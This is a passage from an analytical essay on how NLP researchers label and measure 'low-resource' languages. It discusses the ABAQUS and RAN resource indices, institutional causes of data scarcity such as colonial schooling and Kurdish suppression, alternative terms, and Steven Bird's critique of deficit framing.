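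Translators may not be able to write the language in its own script. For *ChakmaNMT* (2024), researchers in Bangladesh prepared paper forms with 10,000 Bangla sentences for Chakma speakers to translate. Most people they asked could not write the Chakma script, so the translators wrote Chakma in Bangla letters. The project ended with 15,021 translation pairs, including 5,473 single words from a dictionary app.

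Converting text on paper into data requires text recognition that works. Scanning software may turn isiZulu words into English ones. Similarly, *L-ReLF* (2026) reports that commercial tools for Arabic script often change correct Darija, the Arabic of Morocco, into Modern Standard Arabic. Someone who knows Darija therefore has to compare the output with the page. Until recently, nobody knew how well such tools worked for most languages with little data, so *OCR Improves Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2022) introduced a test of text recognition in 60 of them. One archive of Indigenous Latin American languages holds about 10,000 scanned documents that such tools could turn into text.

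These cases show that two languages with equally small corpora can need very different amounts of time and money, which is a good reason to name the obstacle as well as the shortage of data. Money could still help, since a long enough programme could teach people to write Chakma or train a recogniser on Darija.

### One score for 8,168 languages

Other critics want to replace the term with a number rather than a better adjective. Massoud and Ahmadi found "low-resource" or a similar term in more than a fifth of the 22,504 papers whose title or abstract names any language. They propose using the 0-to-100 score from their index, ABAQUS, instead.

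The score has six components. Massoud and Ahmadi count how many of nine large corpora, eleven multilingual models and nine benchmarks include the language, and how many grammars and dictionaries the language catalogue Glottolog lists for it. They score the sixth component, parallel data, from 0 to 100, based on how many of nine parallel corpora include the language (20%), how many other languages it is paired with (40%) and how many sentences there are (40%).

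They then convert each count *c* into a share *n* of a maximum *M*, using logarithms so that the first few items matter most:

*n* = ln(1 + *c*) / ln(1 + *M*), with a ceiling of 1

For corpora, models and benchmarks, *M* is the number of sources. For grammars it is 30 and for dictionaries 20. For parallel data, *n* is simply the score divided by 100. The overall score is the weighted average of the six shares, multiplied by 100:

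*S* = 100 × (sum of weight × *n*) / (sum of weights)

The table works this out for an invented language.

| Component | What the language has | Share (*n*) | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 2 of 11 | 0.44 | 6 | 11.1 |
| Corpora | 1 of 9 | 0.30 | 5 | 6.3 |
| Benchmarks | 0 of 9 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Parallel data | 30 out of 100 | 0.30 | 4 | 5.0 |
| Grammars | 5 | 0.52 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Dictionaries | 2 | 0.36 | 2 | 3.0 |
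| Total | | | 24 | 29.7 |

A sixth grammar would add less than half a point to the language's score, while inclusion in one benchmark would add 6.3. Inclusion in a corpus would also add 6.3 points, whether the corpus held ten sentences in the language or ten million. Apart from the parallel data, the score therefore depends on how many sources include a language, not on the amount or quality of their text. Audits of web corpora have found that data for smaller languages is especially likely to be poor.

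Almost three-quarters of the languages score below 10, and only 2.4% score above 50. Around 36% have at least one grammar, and about as many have a dictionary. But only 210 languages, or 2.6%, appear in any of the nine benchmarks, so developers can't yet use these benchmarks to test systems on many of the languages that linguists have described.

The index also separates languages that Joshi and colleagues group together. Of the class 0 languages on both lists, 12.0% have nothing that ABAQUS counts, 40.7% have only grammars or dictionaries, and 47.3% have at least one digital resource. Their scores run from 0 to 60.

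Such fine distinctions are only partly reliable. When Massoud and Ahmadi randomly changed each weight by up to 50%, almost 97% of the languages that had scored above 0 but below 10 stayed below 10. But when they used equal weights, the order of the languages scoring between 10 and 20 mostly disappeared. The scores can therefore be used to identify languages with almost no resources, but not to give a language an exact rank.

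A single release can also change the standing of hundreds of languages in the index. For 452 languages, the only digital resource listed is Meta's Omnilingual MT, the translation system whose output was below a passable level for more than two-thirds of the languages tested. The index counts the system as a resource for these 452 languages even though it may not translate them usefully.

### What the score predicts

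Massoud and Ahmadi checked the index against the performance of existing systems on five tasks. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. They fitted the weights in the overall score to each task, which should have given that score an advantage.

| Task | Languages | Best single component | Overall score | Number of speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
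| Translation | 807 | 0.49 (corpora) | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Finding a verse's translation among many | 807 | 0.47 (benchmarks) | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 833 | 0.36 (benchmarks) | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Reading comprehension | 112 | 0.69 (parallel data) | 0.65 | 0.27 |

The fifth task, part-of-speech tagging, was inconclusive because the software did well on nearly all of the 71 languages it supports. On the other four tasks, the overall score never predicted performance better than the best single component did. Massoud and Ahmadi therefore recommend using the overall score to survey the world's languages and the relevant component to predict how well a system will do.

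They also write that the overall ABAQUS score consistently beat simple alternatives such as the number of speakers, but their own figures contradict this for two of the four tasks, including translation. For translation, the number of speakers is a better predictor of performance than the overall score, and the number of corpora that include the language is better still.

The tests are weakest for the languages with the least data, where the question matters most. These languages have no test sets at all, and the three broadest tasks use material from the Bible. Models don't learn from benchmarks, so the strong correlation between benchmarks and performance probably reflects the attention that developers had already given to a language.

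Massoud and Ahmadi also found that the scores correlated with the number of speakers (0.456) and with EGIDS (−0.445). The second correlation is negative because lower EGIDS scores mean greater vitality. Each measure alone accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the rankings. Basque and Welsh score far higher than expected for their populations, which Massoud and Ahmadi attribute to dedicated work by institutions and communities.

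Malay is the most striking exception in the other direction. In ABAQUS, Malay has about 250 million speakers but a score of only 24.12, while Indonesian, a standardised form of Malay, ranks 11th in the world. This is partly because developers file most data from the Malay-speaking region under the standard code for Indonesian, while the population figure for Malay covers the whole group of related varieties. The index therefore compares the speakers of a large group with the data for a small part of it. Malaysian usage may well need more data of its own, but much of this apparent shortage would disappear if the two figures covered the same people.

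### Orders of magnitude and moving thresholds

Resource Abundance Notation (RAN), which Coleman and colleagues proposed in 2026, gives the order of magnitude of each resource separately instead of combining them into one score. A 3 stands for thousands and a 6 for millions. The project's page, *About Resource Abundance Notation*, lists Cherokee as 3/2/en-4, which means thousands of fluent speakers, hundreds of sentences in Cherokee alone, and tens of thousands of sentences paired with English.

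RAN records how much data a language has, while ABAQUS mostly records whether data exists, and RAN's notation is short enough to fit in a sentence. It also shows which language the parallel data is paired with. Quechua is written 6/0/en-6/es-3, which means the database lists about a thousand times as many sentence pairs with English as with Spanish, though most Quechua speakers live in Spanish-speaking countries.

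The same entry shows that an exact-looking number can mislead. The zero means fewer than ten sentences of Quechua-only text. But if millions of Quechua sentences have English translations, the Quechua halves of those pairs are themselves millions of sentences of Quechua text. The zero must describe what a contributor found in one kind of source, not how much Quechua text exists.

The database also accepts only increases, unless someone shows that an earlier entry was wrong. *About Resource Abundance Notation* justifies this by saying that resources only grow over time. That is roughly true of published corpora, but the rule applies to every field, including the number of fluent speakers, which matters most for endangered languages. If a language fell from 2,000 speakers to 200, its entry would still show thousands.

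Definitions with exact numbers can also disagree because they count different things. *Which Are the Low-Resource Languages of the Semantic Web?* (Mbengue, Monnin and colleagues, 2026) sorted languages by their number of Wikipedia articles and their number of entries in a knowledge graph, a database such as Wikidata that stores facts as links between people, places and other entities. The resulting groups only partly matched Joshi and colleagues' classes. Some languages had far more entries than articles, which suggests that software could generate text from the stored facts. Where articles outnumbered entries, software could extract facts from the text instead.

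Mbengue and colleagues call a language low-resource if it falls in the bottom quarter on both counts among the languages that appear in both sources. This definition is exact, but the threshold rises whenever other languages gain data, so a language whose Wikipedia doubled in size could still be low-resource. Alastruey and colleagues avoid this problem with fixed limits, including one of 50 million sentence pairs for a high-resource language, but these go out of date when methods change.

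Others use numbers and then adjust them by judgement. *MaXIFE* (2025), a test of how well models follow instructions in 23 languages, combined speaker numbers, digital infrastructure, the maturity of the technology and similarity to other languages, then adjusted the result after consultation with linguists and native speakers. Georgian dropped partly because it has no well-resourced relatives to borrow from. The lack of such relatives matters when choosing a method, but it doesn't show how much Georgian data exists.

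### Amounts without causes

All these measures record how much data exists, not why. Two languages could have identical RAN entries even if speakers of one seldom write it and the other has a century of unscanned newspapers. They might need different remedies, such as literacy classes for the first and digitisation for the second. ABAQUS would not distinguish them either, because it doesn't count undigitised text. Massoud and Ahmadi present their index as purely descriptive and leave its interpretation to language communities and policymakers.

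Better measurement can still help to settle arguments about causes, since a before-and-after comparison needs counts made the same way each time. Anyone who blames an institution for a shortage also needs to show that the shortage is real, and Malay's is only partly real. But the counts don't include the history behind a shortage. Cherokee's entry of 3/2/en-4, for example, doesn't show that, under a federal policy that lasted until 1948, American schools punished Indigenous children for speaking their own languages.

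## The argument that institutions produce the scarcity, and names that say so

A child whom teachers punish for speaking Cherokee is less likely to grow up writing it, or to raise children who can. Some researchers argue that most shortages of language data have a history of this kind, in which schools, governments or companies either worked against a language or did nothing for it. Their argument has four steps:

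1. Schools, publishers, governments, companies and research funders produce most of the text, recordings and software that NLP depends on, or create the conditions in which other people produce them.
2. These institutions served some languages and neglected or suppressed others.
3. Languages with little data therefore lack it because of what institutions chose to do, and would have more if the institutions had chosen differently.
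4. A label that makes the shortage sound like a property of the language therefore puts the responsibility in the wrong place.

Researchers can check historical records to see who produced data and for which languages. They can also investigate whether the missing data would otherwise exist, but that is harder to establish. The conclusion about the label depends partly on whether readers of "low-resource" blame the language, which a survey could test, and partly on a moral judgement. A government that publishes its laws in three languages instead of five hundred causes a shortage of legal text in the others, but it may have had good reasons.

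### Where machine-readable text comes from

Language models need many texts in which similar sequences of words recur. Schneider and Migge point out in *The colonial roots and continuities of AI language culture* that such texts exist because people spent centuries writing in standardised languages. In *Versteasch du mi?*, Platzgummer, McCrae and Ahmadi (2026) attribute much of this to schools. Governments that taught whole populations to read and write one standard language created the conditions for the huge amount of uniform text that developers now use.

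Colonial governments and schools usually used the coloniser's language. Cunningham, Mensah and colleagues (2026), in *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition*, give the examples of English in Ghana, Nigeria and Kenya, and French in Senegal, Ivory Coast and Haiti. These became the languages of official documents and academic publishing, which are among the sources of today's corpora. They conclude that low-resource languages "have been made resource-poor through centuries of institutional marginalization". Their paper proposes a way to audit speech recognisers and contains no new measurements, so they rely on the earlier work they cite for this history.

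Missionaries produced data for the languages of colonised people. According to Brunner (2026), a missionary's grammar is in many cases the first description of a language, and often the only one. The Bible exists in more than 1,000 African languages, and religious texts are the main source of data for many of them. This supports the claim that institutions make data, since a mission could produce a long text in a language that few people wrote. But it doesn't fit an account in which colonial institutions only took resources away.

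Bettina Migge and Britta Schneider mainly criticise the kind of data that missionaries made. According to Khanna and Li's summary of Migge and Schneider's 2025 article, *The material making of language as practice of global domination and control*, missionaries turned fluid ways of speaking into separate "languages" with fixed boundaries, which outsiders could then collect. The international standard ISO 639-3, which gives each language a three-letter code, is based on the same idea of separate languages, and technology companies still use the missionaries' translations and grammars. In their chapter on colonial roots, Schneider and Migge also compare the missionaries' offer to save people's souls with technology companies' offer to "help" those people's descendants by bringing them into the digital world. Migge (2026) extends the comparison to Meta's *No Language Left Behind*.

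The comparison helps explain why so much of the data consists of scripture and word lists. It explains less about why there is so little data, because English has a three-letter code too. Still, the kind of data matters. Keet and Khumalo describe an experiment in which about 20,000 words of recent news were more useful than the Bible for training spellcheckers for modern isiZulu.

### Which languages governments and researchers served

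Adebara and Abdul-Mageed (2022), in *Towards Afrocentric NLP for African Languages*, blame Western institutions less than Khanna and Li suggest when citing them. They attribute the shortage of data mainly to language policy, schooling and the media within Africa, along with poor internet access and unsuitable keyboards, though they also object that NLP researchers design their methods around European languages.

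They start with the fact that many educated Africans can't read or write the African languages they speak, because they went to school in English, French or Portuguese. By their count, only 17 of 56 African countries have an Indigenous national language, and in 14 of those 17 the main official language is still a foreign one. Nigeria recognises three of its 512 languages as regional languages, and Ghana gives institutional status to 10 of 73. Even official status may not produce text. Nigeria still keeps its official records only in a foreign language, and news organisations that broadcast in several languages archive the English bulletins and discard the rest.

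Colonial and African governments may both be responsible for the scarcity. Colonial governments made English the language of examinations and public office in Nigeria, and independent governments kept it there. Blaming only Western institutions leaves out the governments that could change the policy now. Adebara and Abdul-Mageed's main recommendations are for those governments to teach children to read and write Indigenous languages for longer than a few years of elementary school, train the teachers, and use the languages in government and the media.

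They also report that 542 of 578 African languages are in class 0, the class with the least data of Joshi and colleagues' six. The other 36 all have an official, national, regional or educational role, or serve as common languages between groups. This would fit the claim that official support produces data. However, governments tend to give official status to languages that already have many speakers, so the number of speakers could explain some of the pattern. Separating the two explanations would also require knowing how many class 0 languages have official status.

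In *A Material Lens on Coloniality in NLP* (2023), Held, Harris and colleagues looked at researchers instead of governments. They use "coloniality" to mean the patterns of power that outlast colonial rule, and "material" to mean that datasets, software and hardware carry those patterns forward. For example, a researcher with a new method will probably test it in English because the datasets already exist. The results give other researchers a reason to use English too.

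To measure this, they collected about 58,000 NLP papers and identified the countries where the authors worked. Africa and South America have 16.4% of the world's internet users, but researchers there wrote about 2.7% of the papers at LREC, a leading conference on language datasets, 0.6% of a sample of papers presenting new models, and none of the 97 papers in a sample about industrial use. Computing power is also concentrated, as more than half of recent papers that mention using graphics processors come from the United States and China.

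Some of these differences depend on the choice of conference. A European association runs LREC and has usually held it in Europe, which helps explain why 60.3% of its papers came from there. China's share was about 3.5% at LREC but 29.4% among the modelling papers, so not every region outside Europe and its former settler colonies has a smaller share at the modelling stage. Authors' addresses also show only where research happens, which does not explain why a language lacks text.

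Held and colleagues' best evidence that funders' choices matter is that research on the languages of the Soviet Union surged between 1960 and 1980, and research on Middle Eastern languages between 2000 and 2010, both during conflicts with the United States. The number of researchers based in those regions did not rise in proportion, and the surges were too sudden for population or literacy to explain. Keet and Khumalo name Arabic as a language that once had few resources but may no longer, because of additional effort.

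### Suppression and neglect

An institution suppresses a language by banning it, punishing people for using it, or keeping it out of schools and print. It neglects a language when it could have helped and didn't. Suppression is usually easier to prove, because a ban has a date and an author. Anyone who alleges neglect must also show that the institution had some reason to help.

The suppression of Kurdish is well documented. More than 40 million people speak the language, mainly in Turkey, Iraq, Iran and Syria. According to Platzgummer and colleagues, Turkey banned its public use between 1923 and 1991, and governments elsewhere pressed Kurds to use Persian or Arabic in formal settings. In some regions, Kurdish-speaking parents began speaking the state's language to their children. Platzgummer and colleagues conclude that this suppression left few written corpora, which is why NLP researchers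 call Kurdish low-resource.

The varieties of Kurdish allow a rough comparison of languages with different levels of institutional support. Northern Kurdish has 15 to 20 million speakers, most of them in countries that restricted it. Central Kurdish has about 10 million and is an official language in Iraq, where the Kurdistan Regional Government supports it. Each has about 200 hours of transcribed speech, and Central Kurdish appears in four of five well-known benchmarks while Northern Kurdish appears in three. Central Kurdish is therefore at least as well covered with far fewer speakers, as one would expect if government support helps. Southern Kurdish, which schools and governments do not use, has 10 hours of speech, and Laki, which has no institutional support, has two. The comparison suggests that institutional support matters, but other differences complicate it. Central and Northern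 Kurdish use different alphabets, and Southern Kurdish and Laki may have less data partly because they have fewer speakers.

African American English shows that suppression can leave a shortage of data even in a rich country. As Held and colleagues describe, enslaved people could not legally or safely write, so their English developed through centuries of oral tradition. Schools, publishers and broadcasters later excluded it. Most of the text now available comes from social media, and researchers collected it without asking the writers. African American English has very little data compared with standard American English, but a classification that treats English as one language puts both in the highest resource class.

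Some schools still punish children for speaking Indigenous languages, as schools did under the American policy of the last century. Adebara and Abdul-Mageed report that teachers in many African schools forbid children to speak these languages and fine those who do, and that some use corporal punishment. Pupils who fail examinations in a foreign language can't continue past elementary school. This would plausibly reduce how much those children later write, although Adebara and Abdul-Mageed do not measure the effect.

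South Tyrolean German is a case of mere oversight. About 300,000 people speak these dialects in a province of northern Italy. The Fascist government suppressed German there, but since 1972 the province's autonomy has gradually brought German speakers equal conditions, and German now has the same legal standing as Italian. People use the dialect in conversation and WhatsApp messages, but they learn standard German at school and use it for formal writing. Because the dialect has no ISO code of its own, catalogues place it under Bavarian, which makes it hard to tell how much data it has.

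That oversight proved fairly easy to correct for South Tyrolean speech. When local organisations wanted automatic subtitles, researchers gave OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper extra training on South Tyrolean recordings, and the share of words it got wrong fell from 56% to 12%. Southern Kurdish would need more than extra training, because most of its speakers under 50 are also proficient in Persian or Arabic and may stop using Kurdish online.

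### isiNdebele and the isiZulu spellcheckers

Some governments promise to support a language and then do little. South Africa's constitution commits the state to "parity of esteem" among its official languages, including isiNdebele. But Khumalo, a linguist who co-wrote the study of resource levels with Keet, has called the country's language policies "pious articles of faith". Keet and Khumalo use isiNdebele to show what lies behind a shortage. They treat it as one language with varieties in South Africa and Zimbabwe, and judge it on 11 dimensions:

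| Dimension | isiNdebele |
|---|---|
| 1. Written grammar | Dated, and drawn mainly from two isiZulu grammar books |
| 2. Corpora | A Zimbabwean corpus of under a million words, not available online; an annotated South African one of 41,013 words |
| 3. Basic software | No autocomplete, grammar checker or part-of-speech tagger; doubtful access to a spellchecker |
| 4. Researchers, companies and teachers | Fewer than 100 active researchers |
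| 5. Funding | Very little from government or industry |
| 6. Education | A few university courses |
| 7. Government policy | Constitutional promises with little implementation |
| 8. Monolingual dictionary | One in each country |
| 9. Choice of computational grammars | No |
| 10. Large corpora in several genres | No |
| 11. Many tools on many devices | No |

The last three dimensions describe what well-resourced languages have. Keet and Khumalo use the list to sort languages into five levels. Only English is very high, German and Mandarin are high, Afrikaans and Italian are in the middle, and isiXhosa is low. They put isiNdebele in the lowest level, although it has about 3.7 million first-language speakers, newspapers and television news. They think the hardest step is from low to middle, because each missing resource makes it harder to create the others. If few schools teach a language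 well, few students can study it at university, and the country then has few people to train teachers or build software.

These levels are expert judgements, and Keet and Khumalo admit that some boundaries are fuzzy. They also combine possible causes, such as funding and policy, with possible results, such as corpora and software. One can't use the levels to prove that poor funding causes scarcity, because poor funding is one of the criteria for placing a language in a low level. The list is more useful for tracing what happened to a single language. In Zimbabwe, for example, a project started a corpus and dictionaries for isiNdebele in the late 1990s, but the University of Zimbabwe has recently scrapped its isiNdebele grammar modules.

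Resources can also disappear after they are made. Researchers built an isiZulu spellchecker in the 2000s but never released it. A developer then built one from scratch for OpenOffice, a free office suite, but it worked only with older versions and was useless by the early 2010s. A third appeared in 2016 as a separate program with new algorithms. In 2022 CTexT, a language technology centre, produced a fourth for Microsoft Office, but only on PCs.

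Keet and Khumalo blame this kind of repetition on funding that ends and volunteers who lose interest, though they do not say which of these ended each isiZulu project. The case supports the institutional argument well because isiZulu speakers evidently had people who could build a spellchecker, but they lacked an organisation that would release and maintain it.

### Naming the institution and the decision

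Roy and Roy (2026) argue in *Structural Silence* that the scarcity of Bengali data is not natural and reflects "the cumulative effect of institutional decisions" about which research deserves money and recognition. Bengali has about 242 million native speakers and is the official language of Bangladesh, yet it accounts for less than 0.5% of web content. Roy and Roy rule out a small population and a short written tradition as causes, which is reasonable for Bengali. But "institutions" can explain any shortage if the word covers everyone from a village school to Google, and they don't name a funder that rejected a Bengali corpus or a journal that refused to publish one.

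Roy and Roy's best-known figure also provides little evidence about who decided what. They report 67 English tokens (words or pieces of words) for every Bengali one, but the English count comes from one corpus and the Bengali count from another. They acknowledge this and offer the ratio only to illustrate scale.

Their paper does mention one decision whose effect researchers could investigate. Bangladesh raised a duty on mobile data from 3% in the 2016 financial year to 23% in 2024. Roy and Roy mention it because it makes online AI tools expensive for rural students, but it could also discourage people from writing online. Fewer than half of Bangladeshis used the internet at the end of 2024. Roy and Roy say that internet access is not the main reason for Bengali's small share of the web, but they do not estimate its effect. Researchers could compare how much Bengali text people in Bangladesh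 posted before and after the duty rose, using Bengali speakers in India, who did not pay it, as a control.

Other cases involve a more specific action. Turkey's ban has known dates, and it is easy to see how it would reduce Kurdish publishing. The African news organisations that keep only their English bulletins are an even clearer cause, because they made bulletins in other languages and then threw them away. Archiving those bulletins would have cost money, but it would not have required finding new speakers or teaching them to write. The University of Zimbabwe's decision can also be tied to a specific body and course, but it came too late to explain why isiNdebele already had so little data.

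Roy and Roy could fairly reply that no single culprit causes these shortages. They define "structural silence" as exclusion through accumulated design decisions rather than explicit policy. If thousands of researchers each choose English because the datasets are ready, Bengali can fall behind without anyone deciding against it. This explanation is testable. If it is right, research on Bengali should increase when somebody releases a good Bengali dataset.

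This reply supports the claim that institutions cause the scarcity, but it makes them harder to blame, because no one chose the result. The case for a label that assigns blame is therefore weaker for Bengali than for Kurdish. It may still be fair to ask conference organisers and funders to change the incentives now that they know about them.

### Names that include a cause

Keet and Khumalo prefer "low-resourced language" to "low-resource language". They argue that "low-resource" makes the shortage a permanent attribute of the language, while "low-resourced" makes it a state that outside factors produced and people can change. Hebrew and Esperanto show that such change is possible. Hebrew was no longer an everyday spoken language and Esperanto was newly invented, but both acquired resources.

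English speakers don't consistently distinguish "low-resource" from "low-resourced" in this way. A "low-income family" can become rich, even though the phrase has no "-ed". Hämäläinen criticized the label in the form "low-resourced", so adding "-ed" evidently did not remove the objection. "Low-resourced" also doesn't name the outside factors.

Keet and Khumalo object to "under-resourced" because it compares a language unfavourably with a benchmark that writers seldom state. They add that it gives researchers something to blame when a project fails. Enguehard's workshop had used the same word to direct attention to political and economic causes, so the prefix "under-" can suggest that either the language or the government is failing. Scarcity means that supply falls short of demand, so "resource-scarce" does not strictly apply to a language for which nobody has asked for software.

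"Digitally disadvantaged" comes from Mark Davis, a co-founder of the Unicode Consortium. In 2015 he said that close to 98% of living languages were digitally disadvantaged, meaning that the most popular devices, operating systems, browsers and mobile applications did not support them. In *Digitally-disadvantaged languages*, Zaugg, Hossain and Molloy (2022) widened the definition to include three kinds of inequity: gaps in support that keep speakers from using their language, badly designed tools that damage a language or its writing system, and a greater risk of harm from surveillance.

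People who prefer the term "digitally disadvantaged language" object that "low-resource" draws attention to the deficit and away from the power that produced it. For example, engineers in the United States and Britain developed the earliest digital technology, which made English the default. "Digitally disadvantaged" also covers problems that more data would not fix. Social media companies moderate posts in many of these languages poorly, and a larger corpus can make it easier for a government to monitor a language's speakers. But an engineer who learns that Amharic is digitally disadvantaged still doesn't know whether it lacks text, recordings or a good font.

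"Digitally marginalised" has no such clear origin. Zaugg and colleagues mentioned languages' "digital marginalisation" in 2022 without defining the phrase or presenting it as new, so it may well be older. Khanna and Li, and Platzgummer and colleagues, later used the noun in the same way.

| Name | Who uses it | Cause it implies | Where it fits badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-resourced | Enguehard; Adebara and Abdul-Mageed | Someone supplied less than a standard requires | Communities that do not want more technology |
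| Low-resourced | Keet and Khumalo | Something outside the language | Kurdish, because it leaves out the bans |
| Resource-scarce | Some writers on African languages | Supply is below demand | Languages for which nobody has requested software |
| Underserved | Roy and Roy | Providers failed people who needed a service | South Tyrolean German, if its speakers are content to use standard German |
| Minoritised | Cunningham and colleagues; Platzgummer and colleagues | Policy or power lowered the language's status | Bengali in Bangladesh, where it is the official language |
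| Digitally disadvantaged | Davis; Zaugg and colleagues | Unequal digital support, which reflects wider inequalities of power | Mandinka, because most speakers cannot write it on paper either |
| Digitally marginalised | Zaugg and colleagues, Khanna and Li and Platzgummer and colleagues, as a noun | Someone pushed the language to the edge of digital life | Nynorsk, which has state support but which Norwegians write much less often than Bokmål |

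A name that includes a cause is misleading when that cause is wrong. For Kurdish, "minoritised" is accurate and conveys something important that "low-resource" does not. Applying it to every language with little data, however, would assume without evidence that each had been minoritised. Writers can avoid this by using separate words for the shortage of data and for how a language has been treated, as Ahmadi (2026) does in the title of a university course, *Natural Language Processing for Low-Resource and Marginalized Language Varieties*.

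## The objection to describing languages by what they lack

"Under-resourced", "underserved" and "digitally marginalised" all suggest that someone should have given a language more data. Steven Bird, who works on speech technology with Aboriginal communities in northern Australia, thinks more data is the wrong goal for most of the world's languages. He objects to deficit framing, which describes a language or its speakers mainly by what they lack. On this view, it makes little difference whether the writer blames the language or an institution for the lack of data.

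Bird was president of the ACL in 2009 and set up the archive in which Massoud and Ahmadi counted thousands of papers about low-resource languages. He also spent years building tools to record endangered languages, and he includes that work among his examples of what went wrong.

### English as the goal

*Decolonising Speech and Language Technology* (Bird, 2020) begins with Language Technologies for All, a conference at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris. The organisers had warned that people would use a language less and less if the opportunity to adopt such technology was missed. Lorna Williams, of the Lil'wat First Nation in Canada, told the audience that Indigenous people's task was to work out how to speak, teach and maintain their languages "from our ways".

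The organisers' warning was a prediction that, as Bird points out, researchers have not systematically tested. For 25 years linguists had recorded endangered languages, believing that the recordings would lead to teaching materials and that these would help revive the languages. Bird found little evidence that this had done much to save any of them. Speech researchers adopted the same theory but usually measured only the accuracy of their software. Technology may still help some languages survive, but without such tests the organisers had no basis for sounding so sure.

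Bird's clearest example of deficit framing is the "zero resource scenario", in which researchers give a program recordings of a language and pretend that nothing else is known about it. One speech scientist asked a linguist for recordings with translations, but did not want the linguist's transcriptions, dictionary or list of the language's sounds. Bird replies that there is always a word list, and that linguists have studied related languages. There may also be speakers the researchers could ask. The "zero" describes the rules of an experiment, but a reader could easily think it describes the language.

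Bird (2022), in *Local Languages, Third Spaces, and other High-Resource Scenarios*, argues that such experiments assume a world with a centre and a periphery. English, Spanish, Mandarin and Arabic are at the centre, surrounded by languages such as Irish and Zulu, which have standard spelling and some institutional backing. Languages that people rarely write are further out. In this picture, the centre and the edge differ mainly in how much data they have, so progress means collecting enough to move a language inwards. On Bird's account, the label "low-resource" and the call for more investment make the same mistake of treating the position of English as the goal.

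The charge is only partly fair to people who want investment. Krauwer's resource kit did not make English the goal, and a school may want a Zulu spellchecker simply because its pupils write Zulu. Bird doesn't object to that, but he criticizes researchers who assume that every community needs the same tools and then treat missing data as the only obstacle.

A case from the COVID-19 pandemic shows how that assumption can mislead. The Australian authorities told Yolŋu people in Arnhem Land to wash their hands and stand apart. Many Yolŋu live in overcrowded houses, where standing apart is hardly possible, so the advice would have been poor even if perfectly translated. Bird suggests that "stay in your family groups" would have made more sense. Yolŋu elders also objected that the authorities had picked one person to spread the news, instead of letting the community decide what the message should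 be and who should deliver it.

### Local languages and contact languages

Bird calls his alternative multipolar because it has many centres. The standardised languages remain in the middle, surrounded by regions that each contain several local languages. People within a region share a landscape and a long history of contact, which makes it easier to translate between their languages. Contact languages connect them with the outside world. These include creoles, trade languages and regional varieties of standardised languages, such as Aboriginal English.

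If someone issues a tsunami warning in French, software can translate it into English, and speakers of Aboriginal English can restate it in their own variety. People who also speak a local language can then interpret it for their relatives and neighbours. Bird concludes that engineers should make speech recognition and similar tools work for contact languages, because many people already use those languages to deal with governments, clinics and strangers. Even regional varieties of English still get poor support.

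Bird uses "local language" to mean a small, mainly oral language, often Indigenous or endangered. He would keep "low-resource" and "under-resourced" for languages with a realistic prospect of standardisation, such as Irish and Zulu, and drop "acutely under-resourced". He also avoids "high-resource", because it presents the products of technology companies as a virtue of the language, and writes "standardised" instead.

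Bird and Yibarbuk (2024), in *Centering the Speech Community*, give a sense of how many languages this would affect. They divide the world's languages into three groups by their level on EGIDS, the vitality scale:

| Group | EGIDS levels | Languages | Median speakers, by level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional | 0–4 | 490 | 277,000 to 263 million |
| Oral, learnt by children | 5–6b | 5,241 | 2,800 to 34,100 |
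| Oral, not learnt by children | 7–9 | 1,437 | 12 to 1,500, where any remain |

The first group contains fewer than 500 languages, but Massoud and Ahmadi found 1,073 languages described as "low-resource" in papers.

The boundary between the first two groups is less clear than the table suggests. The second includes 1,637 languages at level 5, which EGIDS calls "developing". Some speakers already read and write these languages, but schools do not yet teach literacy widely enough to sustain it. Calling such a language "oral" describes most of its speakers but overlooks those trying to establish a written form. Bird accepts that a language can belong to more than one group and that standardisation can bring a local language into the centre without ending its local uses.

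"Local" also leaves out speakers who live elsewhere, such as those in New York's Nahuatl, Quechua and Hawaiian communities. The word does not suggest that anyone harmed the language, either. Leonard (2023), in *Refusing “Endangered Languages” Narratives*, objects that the usual story about language endangerment plays down or omits the injustices that caused it. "Local" is open to the same objection, since calling Kunwinjku a local language of Arnhem Land omits the Australian schools that punished children for speaking Aboriginal languages.

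### A million words of Kunwinjku

Bird reached these views after one of his own projects failed. In 2016 he went to Arnhem Land to collect a million words of transcribed speech in Kunwinjku, a language with about 2,000 speakers, and use them to build the usual technologies. He tried to recruit people to record stories, but they did not turn up, changed the subject or politely drifted away. Over three years he and his colleagues ran six two-week workshops on language and technology. People tried transcription but soon lost interest. They enjoyed discussing words and their cultural meaning, but nobody expressed a need for machine translation.

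Dean Yibarbuk, the senior elder who wrote the 2024 paper with Bird, speaks 16 languages and helped set up the area's ranger programmes. Yibarbuk wanted newcomers to learn how to behave. People in the community also wanted to pass knowledge on to children and young rangers, and they kept recruiting Bird to help. Bird and Yibarbuk eventually devised three simple tools that helped a newcomer learn Kunwinjku.

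Bird's first tool was an app for learning how to address people. Calling an elder "Dean" is rude in Arnhem Land, where people address each other by kinship terms or by "skin names", which place everyone in a network of relatives. The app attached a recording of the right terms to a portrait photograph, but Bird found it too awkward to ask new acquaintances to pose. A year later he realised that people were happy to take selfies with him. He and a new acquaintance would take one together and record a short conversation about what to call each other.

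Another tool helped with verbs, which are hard to learn because a Kunwinjku verb has 15 slots for prefixes and suffixes. While working with local people, Bird used an ordinary voice-recording app to record himself trying a phrase, someone correcting it, and an English translation. Each recording lasted 10 to 15 seconds. He named each file with a number followed by the translation, and raised the number as he learnt the phrase so that the file moved down the list. For the last tool, he asked several people to show him around on the same route, then walked it alone while listening to their recorded descriptions.

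None of this needed a corpus in the usual sense. Bird made hundreds of phrase recordings, but even 500 of them would total only about two hours of audio, and nobody had to write any Kunwinjku down. The project added nothing to the language's resources as measured by an index such as ABAQUS.

The case is good evidence that a community may have sensible reasons to ignore a data-collection project, but weaker evidence about what thousands of other communities want. Bird was the main user of all three tools, and Bird and Yibarbuk report their own experience without measuring whether local people benefited. They say others can't replicate their route into the community, though they think outsiders elsewhere could also start from what people are already doing.

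Some support comes from Canada. Kuhn, a researcher whom Bird quotes, reports that of the Indigenous communities his team had spoken with, only the Inuit showed much interest in translation between their ancestral language and English or French. Communities more often wanted tools that would encourage people to learn and use their language. The Inuit exception makes sense because Nunavut's government works in Inuktitut as well as English and has documents to translate.

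### Data that speakers withhold

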